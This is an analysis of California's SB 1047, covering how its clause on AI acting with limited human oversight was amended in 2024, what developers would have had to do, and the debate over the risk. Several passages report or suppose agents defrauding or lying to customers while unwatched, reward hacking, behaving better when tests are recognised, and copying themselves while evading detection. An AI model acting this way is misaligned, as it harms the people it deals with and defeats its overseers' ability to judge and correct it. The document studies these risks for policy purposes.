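The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which heard the bill on 18 June, made the largest reorganisation. Its amendments appeared in the text of 20 June. According to the committee's analysis, the bill had been alternating between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and defined the second term by referring to the first. The committee dropped "hazardous capability" as a defined term and moved the four harms into the definition of critical harm. A stray reference to "hazardous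 capabilities" remained in the rules on safety plans until August.

The committee presented this change as a simplification, but it also closed the gap in how the limited-oversight clause applied to models acting unprompted. A critical harm was now one "caused or enabled" by a covered model or a derivative, and "caused" fits a model that does the harm itself. The bill now barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can cause or enable a critical harm", with no mention of an individual using it.

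The committee gave a different reason for rewriting the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Under the old version, developers had to "refrain from" releasing one, and the committee had found a dictionary definition under which "refrain" could mean little more than resisting an impulse. Closing the gap may therefore have been a side effect of the rewrite.

The 5 June text exempted derivatives from most of the requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The committee pointed out that a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the exemption for the copy. Any model that acts unsupervised in a customer's business is likely to be a copy, so this loophole could have excluded much of what the clause was meant to cover.

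#### Why the old comparison failed

The committee argued for removing the requirement that a harm be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, using the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree. It wrote that such a robot "might not be covered" because its creator could have picked up a knife instead.

Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had intended the comparison for information that a model supplies but that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. It makes sense for that purpose, because a chatbot that repeats a school chemistry book adds little to the danger. Applying it to all four harms was a mistake. People have long committed stabbings, theft and arson without computers, so a comparison with what a human could do would exclude many of the crimes that the limited-oversight clause was written for.

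One reading would have saved the old text. The clause listed damage *by an artificial intelligence model* acting autonomously, which nobody can cause with a knife. On this reading, the right comparison was with a smaller, uncovered model. The harm fell outside the definition if such a model could have controlled the robot equally well, and inside it otherwise. The committee was therefore right to say "might". But a developer facing a lawsuit would certainly have argued for the comparison with a knife, so the committee had good reason to remove that argument.

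The 5 June text had another problem covering the robot, which the committee did not mention. The robot's stabbing spree would have caused very little property damage, so it would have fallen far short of the $500 million threshold unless a court assigned a monetary value to the victims' lives. The amendments also fixed this by adding mass casualties to the clause.

The committee replaced the old comparison with an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible". It noted that the drawback was that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the US federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. This concern was about what models tell people, and the exclusion would not cover an attack by a robot with a knife. Replacing the comparison clearly widened the limited-oversight clause.

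### Thirteen days of "serious or violent" felonies

The same rewrite narrowed the clause, a change that attracted less notice. The clause now applied only to model conduct that would constitute "a serious or violent felony" if a human did it with the requisite mental state. The rewrite also removed the list of required results, bodily harm and theft or harm to property.

A felony is a crime punishable by more than a year in custody or by state prison, but "serious felony" and "violent felony" are narrower categories. CalMatters' *SB 1310* (2024), a page on an unrelated bill, notes that California law defines both terms, partly for the Three Strikes Law, which lengthens sentences for repeat offenders. The lists in sections 1192.7 and 667.5 of the Penal Code include murder, voluntary manslaughter, robbery, kidnapping and many kinds of arson. They do not include ordinary grand theft, obtaining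 money by false pretences, embezzlement, vandalism or breaking into computers, whatever the amount. Grand theft counts as serious if it involves a firearm, but theft by an online agent is unlikely to involve one.

Large frauds and thefts therefore fell outside the clause, which left the $500 million threshold with little practical effect. A model could still reach it through arson or explosives, but the crimes by which software is most likely to cause losses of that size no longer qualified. A very large fraud might have come under the fourth item, "other grave harms to public safety and security", but only on a generous reading of "public safety".

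The committee's analysis does not give a reason for the felony limit. It has separate paragraphs on the robot, derivatives, audits and several other amendments, followed by a general line about language changes to clarify the bill's scope and requirements. One plausible reason is that the earlier reference to any violation of the Penal Code was very broad, and "serious or violent felony" was a ready-made way to limit it. The limit also matched the committee's opening theme, the loss of control of autonomous AI. Of all the versions, the text of 20 June came closest to describing a machine that turns on people, because the machine had to act autonomously and the crime had to be grave, usually violent. The limit was in print for thirteen days.

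### From "autonomously" to "limited human oversight"

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill with further amendments on 2 July, and the new text appeared the next day. Each side could call two main witnesses at the hearing, with about two minutes each (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024), so there was little time to go through a definition.

The 3 July text changed the clause in three ways. It replaced "autonomously" with the requirement that the model act "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It replaced serious or violent felonies with Penal Code crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and added soliciting or aiding and abetting those crimes. It also restored a list of results, which now consisted of death, great bodily injury, property damage and property loss.

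#### Two different questions

"Autonomously" and "limited human oversight" overlap, but neither includes all of the other. The first describes how a model behaves, mainly whether it chooses its own steps, and the second describes what the people around it are doing.

The June wording applied to models acting autonomously, and the July wording to models acting with limited human oversight, so some cases would fit one better than the other. If a trading agent picked its own strategies while three supervisors watched every order it placed and could stop it at once, it would be acting autonomously, but its oversight would not be limited in any ordinary sense. If it still managed to commit a crime on the necessary scale, the June wording would fit better. The July wording would fit better if an AI model followed a fixed script, sending the same extortion demand to two million addresses, and nobody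 checked on it. Because the model would make hardly any choices of its own, a developer could have denied that it was autonomous, but would have had a much weaker argument under the July wording.

Most real cases would meet both tests, because people rarely let a model choose its own steps and then watch every one. Among the rest, the July wording probably covered somewhat more, because unsupervised, repetitive work with fixed steps is common, while closely supervising a highly independent agent is expensive and defeats much of the purpose of using one.

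The new wording also had a practical advantage, because evidence of oversight is easier to find than evidence of autonomy. To show that a model acted autonomously, the Attorney General might have needed experts to explain how it reached its decisions. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence would not have helped, since it described systems that vary in their "level of autonomy" without specifying how much autonomy was enough. Evidence of oversight includes staff rosters, approval settings and records of who read what. The meaning of "limited" was still open to dispute, but lawyers could use these documents to argue about it.

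#### The stated reason

No document on the amendments gives a specific reason for replacing "autonomously", which described how the model acted, with wording about how much humans supervised it. In June, the privacy committee said Wiener would keep adjusting the bill's language to clarify it and align its terms with industry standards "without affecting the overall impact of the bill". The Judiciary Committee then described the changes to the definition of critical harm as clarifying.

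In the same text, the drafters kept "autonomously" in the definition of an AI safety incident, and it remained there in the final version. This makes it harder to treat the two phrases as synonyms, since a court would ask why the drafters replaced the word in one place and kept it in the other.

Supporters, however, seem to have treated the old and new wording as synonymous. Their section-by-section summary uses the phrase "autonomously engages" but also discusses an exclusion that was added to the bill in August, so they were still using "autonomously" at least six weeks after it had been removed from the clause. They may have preferred a short paraphrase, but the summary is still some evidence that the people campaigning for the bill did not regard the July wording as a change of policy.

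#### A wider range of crimes

The new limit on which crimes counted mattered more than the new wording on oversight. Theft, fraud, extortion, deliberate damage to property and malicious hacking all require intent, so they came back into the clause. This did more than clarify the clause, since a $620 million fraud by an unsupervised agent, which was not covered on 2 July, probably was the next day.

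The Judiciary Committee's Flash Crash example suggests that someone involved may have been thinking about financial disasters, nearly all of which the felony limit would have excluded. That may have been the reason for the change, but the committee did not make that connection itself, and the crash probably would not have met the new test either.

The reference to soliciting and aiding and abetting partly restored earlier coverage. California law already treats a person who aids a crime as guilty of it, so the earlier versions would have covered some of this conduct without naming it. Naming it removed a possible argument that the clause didn't apply when a model had only persuaded someone else to commit the crime.

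The July text was narrower in one respect. It no longer included "the requisite mental state" in the hypothetical about a human acting in the model's place, and it required a crime involving at least gross negligence. Under the June wording, a court could imagine that this human meant to kill, which would make almost any fatal error look like murder, a serious felony. The July wording would not cover a death caused by an ordinary driving error.

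The table applies the four wordings to invented events in which a covered model acts autonomously with nobody supervising it. The results do not account for the "significantly more difficult" comparison that applied until June. They also cover only this clause, and some of the events could have qualified under another item.

| Event | 7 February | 5 June | 20 June | 3 July onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
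| Robots stab 60 people to death and damage little property | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Robots deliberately burn down occupied buildings worth $600 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sales agent defrauds homeowners of $620 million | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| An agent deletes $700 million of business records by mistake | Unclear | Probably | No | No |
| A driving system kills 100 people through ordinary errors | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No |

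Only the fires qualified under every version of the clause. The fraud stopped qualifying in June and qualified again thirteen days later, in July. The driving errors qualified only during those thirteen days. The amendments therefore did not steadily narrow this clause. The final version covered the stabbings, which the February version probably did not, and it covered large frauds again, but it gave developers more protection against claims based on pure accidents.

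### The August changes around the clause

The remaining changes came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state. FastDemocracy records that the committee placed SB 1047 on its suspense file, a holding list for expensive bills, on 7 August and passed it with amendments on 15 August. The amended text followed on 19 August. The committee made several of the amendments in response to requests from Anthropic and other companies. One amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for developers, but none changed the wording of the limited-oversight clause.

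Two amendments changed how a harm had to be linked to a covered model. The first required the model to have "caused or *materially* enabled" the harm, where the July text had said only "enabled". The July text already used "materially" in its exclusion for models combined with other software. Adding the word to the main definition ruled out trivial contributions, such as correcting the spelling in a fraudster's business plan. The change made no difference when the covered model itself committed the crime.

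The second change added the exclusion for harms that the developer's own activities did not cause or materially enable. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model was no help, the developer would not be responsible under ordinary tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries. Calvin wrote that the amendment made clear that the bill was not intended to override this standard.

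By that account, the exclusion confirmed a limit that courts would have applied anyway. Calvin's example involves a criminal who modifies and uses a model, which is closer to the weapons and cyberattack items than to a model acting without human direction. The exclusion narrowed the limited-oversight clause slightly at most.

Like the comparison that the privacy committee had removed in June, the August exclusion raised the question of what would have happened without the developer's model. But the new comparison was much safer, because it depended on whether the developer's own activities had contributed to the harm that actually occurred. A developer could no longer rely on the argument, available under the old text, that a person could have done equal harm by other means.

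Calvin's overview also describes a narrower exclusion for public information. The July text already required the information to be available from sources other than a covered model. From August, the information had to be *reasonably* accessible to "an ordinary person". In Calvin's example, an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers would no longer be excluded just because each paper was public. The change widened the definition of critical harm, mainly for weapons.

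A change to the cyberattack item had more effect on the limited-oversight clause. In July the Assembly had restricted that item to attacks "by a model providing precise instructions" for them. Read literally, this left out a model that carried out the attack itself. For about six weeks, if an unsupervised model shut down a power grid, the limited-oversight clause fitted the harm better, because malicious hacking was once again among its crimes. If the model carried out the attack under a hacker's close direction, neither item fitted well. The August text fixed this by covering a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack, so whether an attack on critical infrastructure was covered no longer depended on how closely anyone had been watching the model.

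## What developers would have had to do about this harm

SB 1047's duties were the same for all four kinds of critical harm. Some suited the limited-oversight clause well, but others worked only if the developer still controlled the model or if somebody noticed what it was doing.

### Before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was the developer's own plan for preventing critical harm. Under the text the California Legislature passed, the protocol had to include a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, and enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish a redacted copy.

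Developers would have had to explain in the protocol how their tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included giving a model access to tools or data. This mattered for the limited-oversight clause because a model that could only answer questions might become able to empty a bank account once someone connected it to a browser and a payment system. A developer that tested only the bare model would have missed most of the risk.

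"Full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer had to be able to do this promptly. The bill left the developer to decide which conditions would require a shutdown, but it had to write them into the protocol and then follow the protocol. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, for example if hospitals had come to rely on the model.

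Earlier drafts alarmed open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that these developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June amendments allowed developers to put the capability in the hardware instead and excluded derivatives outside their control. The June draft still listed "a covered model" with no condition on who controlled it, and the final text added "controlled by a developer".

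The duty would therefore have worked best for a model running on its developer's own servers. It would have done little about a stolen copy, or one that had spread to machines the developer could not reach, although a shutdown would be most urgent in those cases. The bill partly addressed this by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run models. But that requirement applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a fraud takes far less. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still called the requirement a "kill switch" and warned that the bill's rules for clusters would drive customers away from US cloud providers.

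### Before release

The next duties would have applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. They would therefore have covered work inside the company. For example, a developer would have had to assess an unreleased model before having it write software overnight with nobody watching.

The developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It would then have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards. For this clause, these might have included training the model to refuse criminal tasks, limiting how much money it could move, or requiring customers to have a person approve risky actions. Human approval would make the harm less likely, and a customer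 who applied it properly would no longer be running the model with limited oversight.

Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a model's actions and any resulting critical harm could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to the model. The bill did not prescribe a method, but logs and digital signatures would have been obvious choices. This duty mattered more for this harm than for the other kinds of critical harm, because when nobody is watching a model, its records may be the only evidence of what it did.

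Until June, the bill had required attribution to the model "and any user responsible". The privacy committee's rewrite removed the reference to users, which suits a model that acts on its own initiative, since there may be no responsible user to find. But a developer could then have met the duty with logs that identified only the model. A court applying the clause would also have needed to know who had instructed the model and who was supposed to be supervising it.

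Finally, the developer could not use or release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The June text had "can" instead of "will". The change mattered for this clause because a capable AI sales agent can defraud people, but whether it will depends on its tendencies, its safeguards and the people who use it. Under the final wording, a developer could have found that its model was capable of the harm and still released it lawfully if the remaining risk was reasonable.

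### Audits and incident reports

From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement assessing the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety protocol would not prevent them. The June version of the bill would have required an auditor's certificate before release, starting in 2028. The final text dropped that condition, so customers might have been using a model for months before an auditor first examined it.

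In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) pointed out that auditors would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including its language about reasonable care. Anthropic thought this was probably workable but ambiguous enough to cause concern. Compliance would have been hardest to measure in areas with little agreement on what good testing was, such as unsupervised criminal conduct.

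Developers would also have had 72 hours to report an AI safety incident to the Attorney General. The bill refers to autonomy a second time here, because one kind of incident was a model autonomously doing something "other than at the request of a user". The others were the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm. Each of these counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

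The clause depended on how closely people were supervising the model, while the autonomy trigger depended on whether a user had asked for what the model did.

| Invented situation | Limited oversight? | Behaviour nobody requested? |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells an agent to run a fraudulent shop and leaves it alone for months | Yes | No |
| An agent starts collecting customers' passwords unprompted, and the engineer watching it stops it | No | Yes |
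| An agent told to raise sales starts lying to customers while nobody is watching | Yes | Arguable |

In the first situation, the developer might still have had to report the fraud as unauthorised use if its terms of service banned it. The second involves no critical harm, but the developer would have had to report it if the behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of such harm. The third depends on how specific a request has to be. The user asked for more sales and did not mention lying. If a request covered every method of fulfilling it, the trigger would hardly ever apply, because agents nearly always start from some instruction. It makes more sense to treat methods that the user neither asked for nor would have expected as outside the request.

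The 72-hour reporting period would have begun when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. With an unsupervised model, that could be months after the behaviour started. The duty would have covered only the original model and derivatives the developer controlled, so an agent's misbehaviour on a customer's own servers might never have been reported.

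In an earlier letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, arguing that the short deadline would distract the people dealing with it. The Legislature kept the 72 hours. If a model is still stealing money, a quick first report seems worth some distraction, although three days is little time to work out whether the risk of a $500 million loss has demonstrably risen.

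### Penalties, damages and court orders

The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only if a developer's breach of these duties caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

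These conditions were much easier to meet than the definition of critical harm. The clause set the scale of disaster that developers would have had to prepare for, but the Attorney General could have penalized a failure to prepare that led to much less harm. If a developer had skipped the required tests and a warehouse robot had killed one employee as a result, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty, even though a single death was not a critical harm.

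The penalty would have been minor for a disaster on the clause's scale, since $10 million is less than 2% of a $620 million fraud. Damages would have mattered far more, because the bill set no limit on them. It also allowed punitive damages under existing California law, which requires proof of malice, oppression or fraud. The bill voided contract terms that made customers liable for a developer's own violations, such as failing to test an agent. A developer could still have required customers to supervise the agent closely.

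The Attorney General would still have had to prove that the developer breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. Suppose an AI sales agent lies only when a customer mentions a particular competitor, and its developer did no testing. If no reasonable test would have included that competitor, the failure to test did not cause the fraud.

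Ramakrishnan's law review article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rule that would make such cases easier to bring. If a model behaves much as a human criminal would, courts would let a jury decide whether the developer was careless, even when the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. SB 1047 did not include that rule, but the protocol, test records and audit reports would have given the Attorney General evidence that an ordinary victim might spend years trying to obtain.

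The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, a court order requiring or forbidding an action, before any harm occurred. The June version mentioned full shutdown and deletion of the model as possible orders. Calvin wrote that the August amendments removed those references and brought the bill closer to California's usual rule, which allows injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Anthropic's August letter described the remaining power as narrower but still "a vector for overreach". An injunction may have been the most useful remedy for this clause, because a court could have issued one before all the money was lost.

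### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August, the bill required the safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The June draft explained the phrase only by stating that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The August amendments replaced it with "reasonable care". Calvin said this was because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm.

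A developer could take reasonable care without having reasonable assurance, because care concerns what the developer did and assurance concerns how confident it can be about the result. For example, it might run every known test for unsupervised crime and find nothing, but know that the tests are poor. The change from assurance to care therefore probably helped developers more with this clause than with the weapons item, for which better tests were available.

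thezvi summed up the new standard by writing that nobody would have to prove anything or prevent every harm. That is right about the duties of care, but the bar on release was a separate rule, and its wording did not mention care. A developer could have been careful and still released a model with a serious flaw that nobody had found. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which does not settle whether a hidden flaw counts. Courts would most likely have considered only the risks that the developer could have discovered, as they do in negligence cases, but the text did not guarantee it.

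The new standard was familiar, and for deaths, injuries and damaged property it came close to existing law, because developers already owed a duty of care, as another article on Lawfare notes. But Ramakrishnan shows that negligence law generally gives strangers no claim for purely financial losses, so a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer may owe that customer nothing. The limited-oversight clause covered large frauds, and the bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent them. On this point, SB 1047 went beyond existing law, which Brookings and others thought it mostly restated.

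### Testing for harmful autonomous conduct

To meet these duties, a developer would have had to find out whether its model could commit large crimes without supervision and whether it was inclined to. In 2024, companies mostly tested for ability. Tests for autonomy typically checked whether a model could manage alone on the internet, for example by renting a server and installing a copy of itself on it. Anthropic's July letter listed safety frameworks from four companies that tested each generation of models for dangerous abilities and called for stronger precautions above set thresholds. The letter named AI acting "autonomously in destructive ways" as one of the risks. Anthropic also acknowledged in the letter that it had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own framework to a product launch.

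#### Measuring ability

By 2026, evaluators had better ways to measure how long a model can work alone. One of the best known is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR publishes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to models. It measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which limits the effect of a few very slow ones. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of nearly two hours.

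A 50% success rate, however, is a poor guide to the risk of crime. If someone runs 10,000 copies of an agent and 1% of them steal something, that is 100 thefts. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists METR's work on scaffolds. A developer that tested with a weak scaffold might underestimate what its customers' agents could do. The method is also hard to extend from software to other kinds of work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people.

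Other researchers test whether models can carry out the steps of a dangerous activity. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from 2025 on whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help. One tested many separate subtasks and the other a few longer scenarios, and their results conflicted. Neither tested the whole process, from acquiring resources to evading detection and expanding. A large fraud involves a similar chain of steps, and an agent might write advertisements, open accounts and answer complaints, yet fail to keep all of this up for eight months.

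Some evaluators therefore give agents long tasks in the real world. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that such tests have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, and that an agent's success often depended on whether a person stepped in. For this clause, a run that a person rescued is weak evidence of what the model can do unsupervised. The same survey found that fully autonomous agents often engage in reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This finding is closer to evidence of what models are inclined to do, and it is a reason to examine how an agent got its result. A sales agent's total revenue, for example, would not show whether it had lied to anyone. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined how seven leading models got their results on 36 long research and engineering tasks.

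Independent evaluators also check some companies' work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists both a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reviews of companies' own risk assessments. SB 1047 would have required an annual outside audit, but the auditor would have checked compliance with the bill and would not necessarily have had to retest the model.

#### Measuring inclination

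Tests of ability do not show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to commit a crime. To find out, a developer could put an agent in charge of a simulated shop with a sales target it cannot reach honestly. The developer could vary the pressure, the instructions, and whether the agent appears to be supervised. If the agent lied more often when it appeared to be unsupervised, that would be direct evidence of the danger the clause described.

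If an agent handles 1,000 independent test conversations without committing fraud, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true fraud rate is below about 0.3%, provided that real conversations resemble the tests. At that rate, a business making 310,000 sales of $2,000 each would have at most about 930 fraudulent sales, worth $1.9 million. That is far below the $500 million threshold, but a single lapse by a model that controls dangerous machinery could cause mass casualties.

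The greater financial risk is that real use differs from the tests in a way that changes the agent's behaviour in most conversations. The agent might have a new tool, a harsher sales target or months of stored memories, or it might recognise tests and behave better in them. Repeating the same test another 10,000 times would not reveal these problems, so a developer would also have to vary the test conditions and keep monitoring the agent after release.

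Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages companies from investigating the risks of their models, because whatever they find can become evidence against them. SB 1047 would have weakened this disincentive by requiring tests and by having courts consider how rigorously a developer had investigated risks when judging its care. But the developer would still have designed the tests, and it could have examined its model's abilities in detail while running few tests of what the model would do when left alone.

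## The dispute over whether such harm was a real prospect

In 2024 no AI model was known to have committed a crime on the clause's scale, with or without human supervision, and supporters of SB 1047 conceded this. The two sides disagreed about whether the state should wait for stronger evidence before imposing duties. Most participants argued about the bill as a whole, and only a few discussed AI acting without human control.

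### The case for acting early

Supporters mainly argued that regulation should not wait for harm to occur. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had made this argument in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), and both the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted him. Scharre wrote that AI was advancing faster than governments make policy, that nobody could reliably predict what a new system could do, and that models spread quickly once they exist. He concluded that waiting for "concrete harms" would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

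Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, but that its performance on any single task is harder to predict. A developer could therefore expect its next model to be better at most things without knowing whether it could run a fraud by itself. Wiener accepted that the models of early 2024, trained with about a tenth of the computing power set as the bill's threshold, did not yet have hazardous capabilities. But he argued that they showed "warning signs", and that developers could not rule out such capabilities in larger models without testing.

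He had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on deep learning. Hinton told the Senate committee that when he trained early versions of today's algorithms, nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. This unexpected progress is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those of disaster.

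In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) called the risks "foreseeable". He was most concerned about models that anyone can download. Criminals were already using one to generate child sexual abuse images, and its developer could not recall it. His example involved people misusing a model, but the same reasoning applies to an agent running without supervision on someone else's computer.

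Encode Justice, one of the sponsors, called in *Setting the Record Straight* for action "before the harms have occurred", arguing that lawmakers had reacted too late to social media's spread of misinformation and damage to young people's mental health. Wiener told reporters in August that the bill would "help us get ahead of the risks", according to Brice's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (2024).

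#### Supporters who discussed AI acting alone

Among the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety came closest to describing the limited-oversight clause. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee about new demonstrations of agents that could write code and take "hundreds of independent actions without human oversight". It also quoted METR, a testing nonprofit, which had warned that it was "no longer obvious" that models beyond GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. METR was asking developers to check carefully, not predicting that the next models would do either.

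In August, Bengio and Hinton wrote to the state's leaders with Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they warned of "severe risks" from the next generation of AI if companies built it without enough care. Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* that the professors' concerns included autonomous agents acting without human oversight, as well as weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The professors called the risks "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, but they were judging the whole list rather than autonomous agents alone.

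The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave loss of control more prominence than anyone else. Its analysis began with an open letter in which AI company employees warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The employees were asking companies to be more open about risks, and the committee itself connected their warning to SB 1047. The committee also acknowledged how little was known. It thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and it accepted that models above the bill's threshold might turn out to be "completely harmless".

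The clause also required far less harm than extinction. A large fraud by an unsupervised sales agent could have met its conditions, and a legislator could have worried about such a fraud without believing AI might end humanity.

Wiener could have made this point in August, when critics were calling his supporters "doomers". Instead, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Representative Zoe Lofgren that "Terminator" risks "are not the focus of this legislation". He named new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banking system. Those examples were probably easier to defend, because national security officials already took them seriously. His office still used its phrase "unleash automated crime" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

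### The case that the danger was speculative

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, most directly disputed that this kind of harm was a real prospect. It told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", for which there was "no basis in reality". The committee answered that industry leaders and leading academics had publicly said otherwise, citing a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and by Hinton and Bengio.

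The committee's answer showed that well-informed people held the fear without showing that it was justified, and other well-informed people disagreed. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He responded publicly in September when Hinton endorsed a letter from AI company employees asking Newsom to sign the bill. According to VentureBeat, his consistent position was that such fears are premature and could harm open research. The Stack's *California pushes forward with AI regulations targeting Big Tech* opened with a harsher quotation, which blamed "the illusion of 'existential risks'" on "delusional think tanks".

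Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had a stronger argument because she relied on evidence. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She added that nobody yet had standardised tests to show with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. She did not mention autonomous conduct, but her point about testing applied especially to it, because tests for unsupervised crime were less developed than tests for weapons knowledge.

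Waiting for evidence only works if someone collects it, and SB 1047 would have required developers to run tests and keep records from which a state might have learned whether the danger was real. Lofgren's objection is more persuasive against the bar on release, since a company could have had to withhold a useful model because of a risk that nobody could measure well.

Other opponents made similar arguments. On 15 August, Lofgren and other California Democrats in the House wrote that the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (Roll Call, 2024). In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an industry coalition called the harms "theoretical", quoting only the weapons item. It also cited research concluding that large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills". The think tank R Street published the same passage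 in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, under a heading calling the harms "entirely theoretical". Another 228 people, including the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, signed an *Open Letter* asking for regulation "grounded in evidence".

"Misuse" means a person uses AI to do harm, and an "existential" risk threatens humanity's survival. A $600 million theft by an unsupervised AI agent may be neither. These critics therefore did not address the most ordinary cases under the clause, although Wiener had hardly raised them either.

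#### Applications and present harms

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that danger comes from how people apply a technology. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (TIME, 2024), he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wanted legislators to regulate harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography and fake product reviews, and warned against "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms".

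Ng's comparison works well for misuse but less well for agents, because a motor does not choose its next step. Still, an agent can empty a bank account only if it has access to one, and usually a business has to provide that access. Ng could fairly have answered that regulators would learn more from examining how the business had deployed the agent than from examining the model alone.

In Fortune, Fei-Fei Li (2024) wrote that "most alarmingly" the bill did not address harms such as bias and deepfakes. Lofgren said it also neglected environmental damage and job losses.

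Wiener replied to Lofgren that California usually considers bills one at a time. Legislators had introduced more than 50 bills on AI that session, and about 30 were still moving forward, including several on deepfakes, election disinformation and automated decisions. That is a good answer to the claim that SB 1047 was distracting the Legislature, but the bill could still distract companies by leaving safety staff testing for rare disasters with less time to test for discrimination.

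Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, discussed the idea of an out-of-control machine in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* and concluded that he was "not sure the benefits are worth the costs". His objection is more modest than the Chamber of Progress's, because someone can take the danger seriously and still think the bill was a poor way to reduce it.

| Who | View of the bill | Discussed AI acting without human control? |
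|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | For | Yes, agents taking hundreds of actions |
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | For | Yes, as one concern among several |
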